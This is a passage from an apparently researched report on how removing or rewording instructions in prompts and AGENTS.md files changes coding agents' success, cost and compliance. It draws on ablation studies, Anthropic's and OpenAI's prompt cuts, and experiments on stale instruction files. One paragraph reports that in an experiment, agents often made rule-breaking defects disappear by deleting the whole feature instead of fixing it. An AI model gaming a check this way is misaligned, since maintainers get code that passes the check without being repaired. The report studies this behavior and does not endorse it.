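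For this reason Mohammadi reports three numbers for each piece: its effect alone, its effect when added last (the leave-one-out result), and the average. A developer who wants to delete a single rule needs only the leave-one-out result, because the other rules will stay. To delete several rules, or most of a product's system prompt, the developer has to test the shortened prompt itself. Deleting one rule and rerunning the tests before choosing the next takes little work, and it shows whether the first deletion has made another rule necessary.

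### When single losses exceed the total

An ablation of agent software shows the opposite pattern to the Sanskrit one. In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a framework that helps small language models use tools, then removed four modules one at a time and measured average accuracy on 13 benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 8.9 points without the module that shortens and restructures prompts, 6.2 without the one that estimates how hard a task is, 4.7 without the one that splits tasks into parts, and 3.4 without the memory module. These losses add up to 23.2 points, but removing all four modules together lowered accuracy by only 12.3. With the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models, removing all four also lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the separate losses.

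Single losses that add up to more than the joint loss suggest that the modules depend on one another, as in the second column of the made-up table. Srivastava and colleagues instead attribute the excess to "overlapping coverage" between the modules. But if the modules could replace one another, removing any one would do little harm, and the single losses would add up to less than the joint loss. Dependence is plausible here because the module that estimates difficulty decides which tasks go to the module that splits tasks. If either is missing, hard tasks may no longer be split properly, and both ablations then count the same loss. The modules are software, not instructions, so only the arithmetic applies to prompts.

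### Rewording instead of removing

An ablation can also replace part of the prompt with different wording. *From Monolithic to Modular* restores the original wording of two of the four segments in its automatically optimised prompts, one at a time. Restoring the original task wording lowered the average score by 0.104, roughly three times as much as deleting the role or the output format did. Restoring the original context lowered it by only 0.003.

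These figures measure the gain from rewriting each segment, not the segment's importance. A prompt with the original task wording still contains a task, so the 0.104 is the gain from rewriting that wording. Deleting the task altogether would presumably reduce performance far more. The tiny figure for context may only mean that the optimiser had barely changed the context.

More than half of the 0.104 also comes from one of the five datasets, GSM8K (a set of school math problems), where the score fell by 0.280. On the other four, using the original task wording lowered the score by 0.060 on average, and deleting the output format lowered it by nearly as much, 0.049. On GSM8K, deleting the output format raised the score slightly. Perhaps the rewritten task already explained how to give the answer, in which case these two segments overlap.

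Rewording a prompt often doesn't help. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six automatic methods for optimising prompts on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored lower than the original. But on one task all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. They found that optimisation helped only when a task rewarded a format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. They propose a ten-minute test to check for this kind of room to improve before running a full optimisation.

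They also checked whether the prompts of separate agents in one system affect each other, and found no significant interaction. Overlap may therefore be more of a problem between rules in the same prompt than between agents. *MAS-PromptBench*, a benchmark for systems of several agents, gives some reason to doubt this. The prompt optimiser GEPA improved single agents on all five of its tasks, but its effect on groups of agents ranged from large gains to severe losses.

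The improvements can carry over to new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimised pair of prompts raised the average score by 0.079 on 500 tasks that the optimiser had not seen. The optimiser kept a shorter version because the last two it tried were longer and did worse in validation.

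## Repository instruction files that agents follow without solving more tasks

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so an instruction can change much of what it does without changing whether the final code works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with and without instruction files. With a file, the agents ran more tests and used the tools the file named. They solved about as many tasks as without one, but each task cost roughly a fifth more.

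### The same tasks with and without a file

Many coding agents have a command, often called `/init`, that makes the model study a repository and write an instruction file for it. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar compared these generated files with ones that developers had put in their repositories, and with no file at all. Both kinds of file are in use. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, and about 16% of those repositories had text typical of an `/init` command.

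The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems from 11 popular Python repositories. None of those repositories has an instruction file from its developers, so on these tasks the team could only compare having a generated file with having none.

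To test instruction files written by developers, Gloaguen and colleagues built a second benchmark, CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. They started from 5,694 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those whose behavior a test could check. Many had no usable description or tests, so a model wrote both and the team reviewed them. Each new set of tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' solution. The developers' instruction files average 641 words.

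### Little change in success, higher cost

These are the shares of tasks solved, in percent:

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CtxBench, no file | CtxBench, generated file | CtxBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
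| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Generated files lowered the agents' average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on CtxBench (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points on CtxBench (p = 0.21). Together, the four agents succeeded in 329 of 552 CtxBench attempts without a file, 319 with generated files and 342 with the developers' files.

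Agents did 4.2 points better with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), a relative gain of 7% according to Gloaguen and colleagues. This was the only significant difference among four comparisons, and Holm's correction would raise its p-value to about 0.15, so the advantage is uncertain.

Developers' files may also have a modest benefit. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6.

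Gloaguen and colleagues have changed how they describe these results. In their February abstract, they wrote that the files "generally reduce task success rates". In the abstract they submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they wrote "no improvement" instead, and in the revised paper they find no significant effect in either direction. People who cite the paper as proof that instruction files make agents worse are relying on the February wording.

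The evidence on cost is much stronger. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and every agent took more steps. For GPT-5.2 on CtxBench, the average cost was $0.38 without a file, $0.57 with a generated one and $0.54 with the developers' own. Longer files did not cost visibly more than shorter ones, so most of the increase probably comes from the extra work agents do, not from reading the file.

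### How closely agents follow the files

Gloaguen and colleagues measured compliance mainly by counting how often agents used particular tools. Agents used uv, which installs Python packages and manages the environments they run in, 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and less than 0.05.

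This comparison isn't quite an ablation, because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already relies on it, and the agents might have used uv in those projects anyway. But the team also compared the same tasks with and without a file, and the agents used uv and the repository's own tools more often when they had a file.

In controlled tests, a single rule can have a large effect. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), coding agents never made a particular design choice in 60 runs without a rule, but made it in all 60 runs when the instruction file asked for it, a difference of 100 percentage points on this report's measure of control. Putting the rule in the task description worked equally well.

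McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. Changing the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance, and neither did moving the rule from top to bottom. The coding task mattered more: compliance differed by 26 points between two of the tasks. Compliance also tended to decline during a session, with the odds of compliance falling by about 5.6% for each additional function the agent wrote.

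Agents follow rules in real projects less reliably. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected instructions from 268 repositories and had a model write a script to check each one against the code that agents later committed. They could evaluate 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of these every time and 37.3% never, and the average compliance rate was 59.8%.

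Some of those failures are measurement errors. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly checked what the instruction asked for. A common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a file name, as the only acceptable answer, which made agents look less compliant than they were. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, so many of the rates of 0 and 100% come from one or two observations. Even so, the claim by Gloaguen and colleagues that agents follow these files well is safest for named tools and other simple, concrete requests.

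### How agents can comply without solving more

If an instruction affects success only through the behavior it asks for, its effect is a product:

change in success = share of tasks where behavior changes × average change in success on those tasks

Suppose "use uv" changes how an agent installs packages in 90% of tasks, and in one of every hundred such tasks this turns a failure into a success. The instruction then shifts the choice of tool by 90 points but raises success by only 0.9 points, which an experiment with 138 tasks would almost certainly miss. The assumed rate of one in a hundred is low because uv and pip, Python's standard installer, mostly install the same packages, and the finished program rarely depends on which one the agent used. McMillan's comment is an extreme case because a program ignores its comments when it runs, so every function could include it without changing any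 test result.

Extra testing is more likely to help, but only if it exposes a fault that the agent would otherwise miss and can repair. Agents given instruction files ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files, but solved about the same number of tasks. Perhaps they already tested enough without the files for the problems they could solve.

A small experiment supports that guess. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks, three times per condition. Claude Code solved 24 of 45 attempts without a file and 25 with the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt. Codex solved 30 of 51 without a file and 29 with it. An experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time, so these similar results are weak evidence on their own. But Khatri also examined four tasks that the agents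 had nearly solved.

In one of them, an agent had to refresh a login token before it expired. Its code instead tried again after the server rejected the old token, passing 109 tests and failing one. The other three failures were also design or coding mistakes, such as a check for invalid input that the agent had connected wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. A file written with the task in mind could have included an instruction to refresh the token early, but developers write instruction files before they know which tasks will come up.

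Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that instructions also make the work harder, because agents with instruction files used more reasoning tokens, which a model generates to think through a problem before it acts. With generated files, GPT-5.2 used 22% more on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on CtxBench, while GPT-5.1 mini used 14% and 10% more. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more on CtxBench and GPT-5.1 mini used 2% more. Harder tasks are one possible cause, but the agents also took more steps with a file, and they may have reasoned as much at each step as they did without one.

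### Overviews and missing documentation

Eight of the 12 developers' files in CtxBench include an overview of the repository, as do nearly all the files generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these overviews help agents find the right code by counting the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with them because it searched for the instruction files and read them, sometimes repeatedly, although their text was already in its prompt.

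Agents can find most of what an overview contains by listing folders and reading the README. To test whether this explains why instruction files don't help agents solve more tasks, the team generated the files and then deleted the other documentation, including example code and every file that ended in `.md`. With that documentation gone, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average in the three agents tested, and did better than the developers' files. The team left Claude Code out of this test because it was too expensive.

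That result fits the idea that generated files mostly repeat existing documentation. It also suggests that developers of poorly documented projects may be right when they say an instruction file helped. The developers' files may have done worse because they relied on documents that the team had deleted. In Zarzycki's census, about 18% of the statements in a typical project's instruction files are references, such as commands and pointers to other material.

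### Removing one category at a time

In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues tested the effect of removing one whole category of content at a time from the generated files. They had GPT-5.4 delete the testing instructions, the overview or the tooling instructions (how to set up the project and which tools to use), then reran GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks.

| Category removed | CtxBench success | SWE-bench Lite success | CtxBench cost | SWE-bench Lite cost |
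|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 54.4% | | |
| Testing | 66.7% | 57.7% | −21% | −16% |
| Overview | 62.3% | 54.2% | −15% | −8% |
| Tooling | 63.8% | 53.7% | +2% | −17% |

None of the changes in success is significant. Removing the testing instructions made both benchmarks significantly cheaper to run, and removing the tooling instructions did the same for SWE-bench Lite, so agents were evidently acting on these parts of the file.

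The fall of almost 6 points on CtxBench when the overview was removed (p = 0.15) is hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9 points from the whole generated file, while the three losses add up to 11.6. The categories could depend on one another, as the modules in EFFGEN seemed to, but chance is a simpler explanation for differences of two to eight tasks.

An ablation works better when it measures something the rules directly mention. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested 16 rule sections that together cut the average length of GPT-4.1 mini's code from 1,041 to 454 characters. Removing the three sections on the form of the output added 153 characters, removing the one on brevity added 62, and removing the two on correctness tactics added just 10. The effects of removing each of the six categories separately add up to only 325 of the 587 characters saved,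 so the rules overlap a good deal, as in the Sanskrit study.

*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) avoided the limits of leave-one-out by testing all 31 combinations of five instruction categories. Agents had to rebuild five small Python libraries using only a generated instruction file. GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests in 13% of cases and Gemma 4 in none. Files with every category were not reliably better than shorter ones. However, a model wrote a new file for each combination, so combinations could differ in how they worded a category as well as in which categories they included.

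The choice of rules may matter less than the people who write them expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly selected rules worked about as well as rules people had chosen, and only prohibitions helped on their own.

### Faster runs in another experiment

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that instruction files make an agent faster, which seems to conflict with the higher costs in the ETH study. They ran Codex on 124 small tasks with and without the repository's AGENTS.md.

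| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex (two models), Qwen Code | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Tasks with developers' files | 138 from 12 repositories | 124 from 10 repositories |
| Correctness | All tests must pass | Not tested |
| Effort | Steps and cost in dollars | Running time and tokens |
| Effect of developers' files | More steps, higher cost | Median time −29%, median output tokens −17% |

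Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 of the tasks by hand to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not check whether the code worked. An agent can finish early because it found the right file quickly or because it skipped a necessary check. The success rate could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The studies disagree about effort partly because the teams counted different things. Lulla and colleagues found significant reductions in running time and in output tokens, the tokens the model writes. But an agent reads far more than it writes. In the median run without a file, it processed about 117,000 input tokens and wrote 2,925. With a file, the median number of input tokens rose by 3% and the mean fell by 10%, but neither change was significant, so it is unclear whether the files would have lowered the total cost.

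Different measures can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with a closely related model, and its average number of steps on CtxBench rose from 12.1 to 13.6 with the developers' files. Differences in the tasks and files may account for the rest of the gap. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that such descriptions save the agent from exploring, but they did not analyze its steps, and Gloaguen and colleagues' count of steps to the first relevant file does not support that idea.

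Khatri's experiment suggests that a file may also save time by discouraging full test runs. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with the warning in its prompt. The average run time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from five tasks and Khatri noticed it only after the fact, so it is only a lead. In Codex, the files hardly changed the running time.

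Still, the warning shows why one file can make an agent cheaper to run and another more expensive. An agent does more work when a file tells it to run all the tests, and less when the file warns that they are slow. Whether the average cost over many files rises or falls then depends on which kind of instruction is more common.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All 438 tasks in the ETH study are in Python, which is so common in training data that the models probably know its usual tools. An instruction file could be more useful for a language or tools that the models know less well. The study's models are also about a year old. Khatri found no gain with the newer Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 either, but those tests were also only in Python.

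Each agent attempted each task only once per condition. On CtxBench, which has 138 tasks, the standard error of each success rate is about 4 points, so the largest drop in the study, 8 points for Sonnet 4.5 with generated files, could be partly or wholly due to chance.

CtxBench's task descriptions are also unusually clear, which may leave less for an instruction file to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, success without a file rose from 57.0 to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3 to 46.9% for Qwen3. These changes were far larger than those from any instruction file in the study. Even with the original, vaguer descriptions, generated files did not reliably help. They lowered GPT-5.2's success by 2 points and raised Qwen3's by 2.

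The most important omission is style. In Zarzycki's census, 74.4% of the projects with instruction files have at least one rule about code conventions and quality, more than for any other subject. Many also have rules for commit messages, the notes that describe each change. Functional tests usually pass whether or not the agent follows these rules. Gloaguen and colleagues also made the tests for 25 CtxBench tasks less strict. In one case, they stopped requiring an exact error message and checked only that the command failed.

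A maintainer may well reject code that passes every test but ignores the project's conventions, or spend time correcting it. An instruction file that prevents this is useful even if the agent solves no more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend using instruction files only for unusual practices that the README doesn't cover. Maintainers need to keep those instructions current, because an agent that follows a file closely will also follow it when it is out of date.

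## Instructions removed from coding agents in everyday use

Companies that sell coding agents also test their own prompts by removing parts of them. Anthropic reported two results for Claude Code in 2026 that seem hard to reconcile. In April it removed one short instruction from the system prompt because coding was worse with it, and in July it announced that it had removed over 80% of that prompt with no measurable loss.

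### A length limit that lasted four days

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026, it added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and 100 words in the final answer, "unless the task requires more detail".

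Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one of these evaluations with the limit in place. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

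The limit can't explain most of the complaints, which began in early March. Anthropic also blamed a lower default reasoning level and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It had fixed both by 10 April.

A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest evidence for the "outsized" effect on intelligence that the post attributes to the line. Anthropic gives no error bars and doesn't say whether it means percentage points or a share of the score. Two months earlier, in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic had advised scepticism of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match, because changing the computing resources alone moved scores on one benchmark by 6 points. A company comparing two prompts can keep the hardware the same, but scores still vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found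 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Testing many lines on many evaluations also makes a chance drop on at least one of them more likely.

On the other hand, the drop appeared in two models, and the limit could plausibly do harm. An agent's earlier text becomes part of the input for its next step, so if it can't write down in full why a test failed, it may choose a worse fix, although its separate reasoning should make up for some of that. Anthropic also says the limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have done less damage in a different prompt. The post doesn't report how much the limit shortened the agent's answers.

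### Over 80% of the prompt removed

The second announcement, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), came on 24 July. In it, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team wrote that the company had cut the system prompt for its more advanced models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and had found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". His colleague Cat Wu explained in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison that older models keep the full prompt (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison, 2026).

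One reason Anthropic gives for removing instructions is that they conflicted. Claude Code combines its system prompt with the user's request and with skills, which are sets of instructions loaded when a task needs them. In its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do it.

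The other reason is that newer models have better judgement. Anthropic wrote strong rules to prevent earlier models' worst mistakes, and accepted that those rules would sometimes be wrong. Wu said that some instructions were right about 90% of the time. One required the agent to verify every change to the user interface, even when the user only wanted a quick text edit. The team reworded it to ask for a check after larger changes, though Wu conceded that "large" is vague too.

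Anthropic published no measurements to support either reason. The deleted rules might have done little for older models too. Running the short and full prompts on both generations would test this directly. If better judgement explains the result, only the older models should do worse with the short prompt. Anthropic keeps the full prompt for older models, which suggests that it expects them to do worse without it, but it hasn't published the comparison.

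The April and July results are compatible, because a prompt can contain many rules that barely affect test scores and one that lowers them. The length of a rule is a poor guide to its effect. When rules overlap, removing them one at a time makes each look unnecessary. The July result avoids this problem because Anthropic evaluated the shortened prompt itself.

### The rule on code comments

*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the instructions visible in two versions of Anthropic's coding agent and found that a ban on all code comments "unless asked" disappeared in September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out. Anthropic seems to have added a milder rule later, since the July post quotes an older prompt that told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and to keep any comment to one short line.

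Anthropic says older models often wrote incorrect comments, so it accepted a rule that was wrong for some users and for complex code that needs a longer explanation. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

This replaces one rule with another, which should change the output a good deal. In a heavily commented file, an agent that follows the old rule adds almost no comments, while one that follows the new rule adds many. The program's tests pass either way. To measure the change, a tester could compare the share of comment lines in the agent's code with the share in the rest of the file. Anthropic gives no such figures. Its claim of no loss is about task success, so it doesn't show how much the old rule controlled the output.

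### Which evaluations would detect a loss

Wu told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the system prompt improves the output. The team optimizes first for whether Claude, given a full description of a task, can fix a bug and pass all the tests. It is also building evaluations of behavior that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Anthropic has described earlier evaluations of concision and over-engineering, so it tests for more than working code. But the July claim covers only coding evaluations, which are the company's own and unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether they include tasks on which the deleted rules would matter.

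A November experiment shows that a test can miss the effect of a removal if it measures the wrong outcome. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents had to repair pull requests that broke a project's rules. An agent can eliminate such a defect by deleting the whole feature, and when agents worked alone, Claude Fable did this in 35% of its runs and Claude Sonnet in 25%. The experimenters also tested a workflow with and without an automatic check for such deletions, running it five times on each of 25 defective pull requests. Defects disappeared about as often without the check as with it. But without it, the share of runs that repaired the code instead of deleting the feature fell by 15 percentage points for Claude Haiku, to 54%, and by 21 points for Sonnet, to 70%. A tester who counted only the remaining defects would have concluded that the check was useless. The experiment removed software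 rather than an instruction, but a tester could miss the effect of removing an instruction in the same way.

A loss can also be too small to measure on a general benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. If a tester runs each of two prompts n times on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is therefore at least

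1.5 × √(2/n) points,

or 2.1 points with one run each. Suppose a deleted rule matters in 2% of tasks, and the agent solves all of those with the rule but only half without it. Overall success falls by 1 point, and the tester needs at least 18 runs of each prompt before that loss is twice its standard error. On tasks chosen because the rule applies to them, success falls by 50 points, and a few dozen tasks are enough to detect it. Anthropic hasn't published how many tasks or runs its "no measurable loss" rests on.

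An unchanged score could also hide two effects that cancel out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that deleting rules changes both the guidance and the length of the input. An experiment in *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, separates the two. The agents received records of earlier work, and the testers deleted every line that a word-based filter had flagged as an instruction. The agents then averaged 0.60 more successes per case, out of four attempts, than with the full record. When the testers instead deleted the same number of unflagged lines at random, the gain was 0.48. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having less text, regardless of which lines were deleted.

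Those records were long transcripts, so trimming a system prompt may help less. But if the shorter Claude Code prompt gave even a small benefit of this kind, it could have offset a small loss from the missing rules. Replacing the deleted rules with neutral text of the same length would test this.

### Text that moved elsewhere

Some of the missing 80% is still available to the agent. Anthropic moved its instructions for code review and for verifying work into skills, and it put advice on using tools into the descriptions of those tools. The agent now loads some tool descriptions only after searching for them. When the agent loads the verification skill for a task, it still receives instructions on verification, so the comparison on that task measures the effect of moving instructions more than the effect of removing them.

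How much the 80% cut removed also depends on what was counted. Wu called it a decrease in tokens, but Claude Code has no single system prompt. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection extracted from the software, listed more than 500 separate pieces of text in June, many of which the agent uses only in certain situations. In the version from September 2025, the main prompt had 169 lines and the tool descriptions had 851, so cutting 80% of the main prompt would have shortened the two together by only 13%. The proportions may have been different by July 2026, but a large cut to the system prompt can still remove only a modest share of the text the model receives.

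### Shorter prompts at OpenAI

OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, with 41–66% fewer tokens and 33–67% lower costs. The company calls these ranges "directional". It advises removing repeated instructions, removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions, but the figures don't separate the effects of these changes. Part of the token saving probably comes directly from the shorter prompt, which is included in the agent's input at every step.

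OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives much the same explanation as Anthropic: older prompts often prescribe too much because earlier models needed more help. Neither company has published the full and shortened prompts with results for each. Companies also have more reason to publicise a successful cut than a failed one, so these reports probably overstate how often deleting instructions is safe.

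OpenAI's newer advice suggests that developers should add instructions for a new model as well as remove old ones. *Using GPT-6.2* recommends revisiting rules like "be concise", since GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. But when the user's intent is unclear, Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, so the guide offers several paragraphs of new instructions telling it to carry on. The guide also suggests coding rules, including one that asks for readable comments.

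OpenAI recommends shortening a prompt by starting from one that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations after each removal. This makes the results comparable, but it wouldn't have caught the problem with Anthropic's length limit, which passed the first set of evaluations. After the April episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a gradual release and a longer trial period for changes that might make the agent less capable.

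### Thirty rules that never arrived

At the software company Optimum, most of the rules written for a coding system accidentally did not reach the model. Over about a year, developers wrote rules for the agents in Optimum Codegen, the predecessor of a system called Kogen, on matters such as handling failures, what to log and when to stop. In August 2026 they checked how many of the rules the model received. *Check what your agent actually receives* (Sarajčić, 2026) reports that the agents that build the software received one of 31 rules. Those agents worked from a one-line system prompt that named their role and asked for a result in a set format.

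Two faults had stopped the agents' rules from loading. Most rules were in files that load only when the software starts an agent under its role name, and a rewritten program had stopped passing that name on. Other rules were imported by a CLAUDE.md file from the `_core` folder, but in May a formatting tool had put a backslash before the underscore, which broke the import. Neither fault caused an error message. An automatic check compared two of the instruction files and passed because they matched, even though neither was loading.

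Nobody noticed a difference in the agents' work during this unplanned ablation of 30 rules, but that is weak evidence that the rules were useless. Sarajčić reports no measurements of the agents' output before and after, and rules about failures matter only when something fails. The import had been broken for about three months, but the rules that depended on the role name disappeared only with the rewrite, which may have happened shortly before the check.

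The case suggests that an ablation may also find no effect because the instruction never reached the model, which would make both conditions the same. Sarajčić points out that a missing rule looks from the outside like one the model ignores. He recommends putting a different meaningless string in every instruction file and asking the model to list the strings it can see. If it repeats one exactly, that file almost certainly arrived, because the model could hardly have guessed the string. A missing string is less conclusive, since the model may have left it out, but the developer then knows which file to check.

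## Outdated instructions that agents follow anyway

Most of the rules at Optimum never reached the model. Other rules reach the model long after they have become outdated, because developers change their code and forget to update the instruction file. Agents keep following these rules even when the code contradicts them.

Outdated lines are common in instruction files. In a survey by Treude and Baltes, an automatic checker flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories (cited in Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository included an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

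### Print or logging

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file conflicts with the code. For instance, the file may specify `print` for progress messages while every existing module uses Python's logging library. Each project comes with a feature request that doesn't mention conventions, but the agent has to choose between following the file and following the code four or five times. Across the projects, there are 16 kinds of choice, including how to format strings and how to store amounts of money.

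Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol worked on every project twice in each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the agents had only the project's own file. In the other, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It told the agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in their final reply.

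| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Choices that match the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that match the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Code replies that name the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex replies that name the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code runs that pass all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
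| Codex runs that pass all tests | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the one-sentence instruction, coding agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Adding it raised the share of choices that followed the code by 87 percentage points.

The overall pass rate also rose, from 89.4% to 100%. All 17 failures came from the 20 runs in which Codex rewrote existing modules to match the file. In one failed run, it replaced an enumeration called `Column` with plain strings, and the project's tests could no longer import it. The choice of convention in the new code had little to do with the failures, since in the other 140 runs without the sentence, the agents mostly used the outdated convention in their new code and passed every test.

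Following the file is sometimes correct. A team that has just decided to move from `print` to logging may write down the new instruction first and change the code later. The agent then sees the same conflict, but the code is what's outdated, and Xu and Wu's sentence would make the agent copy the old code. They tested only projects with an outdated file, yet they recommend that companies build this rule into their agents' system prompts.

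### What agents do without a written rule

Xu and Wu didn't run their projects without an instruction file, so they didn't measure the default, but their design gives a rough lower limit for the file's control. Each kind of choice occurs about equally often in both directions, so an agent that ignored both the file and the code and used its favourite conventions would match the file about half the time. An agent that copied the code would match it less often. The file therefore raises the match rate by at least about 40 percentage points.

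In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) compared what agents do by default with what they do under a written standard. The agents wrote a series of small functions in a project whose code uses good practices, such as storing money as whole cents. Depending on the trial, the project had a written standard that agreed with the code, a standard that required the worse practice, or no standard. The researchers ran ten trials of each kind and scored 3,385 decisions in all.

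| Written standard | Decisions that use the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demands the worse practice | 0% |

The agents obeyed both the correct and the outdated standard in every decision. With no standard, they copied the better practice from the code only a third of the time. The correct standard therefore raised the share of good decisions by 67 percentage points, while the outdated one lowered it by 33. Two thirds of the bad decisions made under the outdated standard would probably have happened without it.

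If agents often ignore existing code when no rule tells them to copy it, then deleting the outdated file would not have brought Xu and Wu's projects to 91.4%. The added sentence therefore probably does more than cancel the file. This comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different conventions and models.

### A free choice between two conventions

The effects in these tasks are large partly because the model can write a `print` call and a logging call equally well, and the user's request doesn't specify which to use. The new feature usually works with either, so the agent rarely gets an error message that would make it reconsider.

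Prompts often have incomplete control even over a free choice. In McMillan's experiment, the agent with a typical instruction file wrote the comment `// @tracked` in only 67.7% of functions, although any model can write it.

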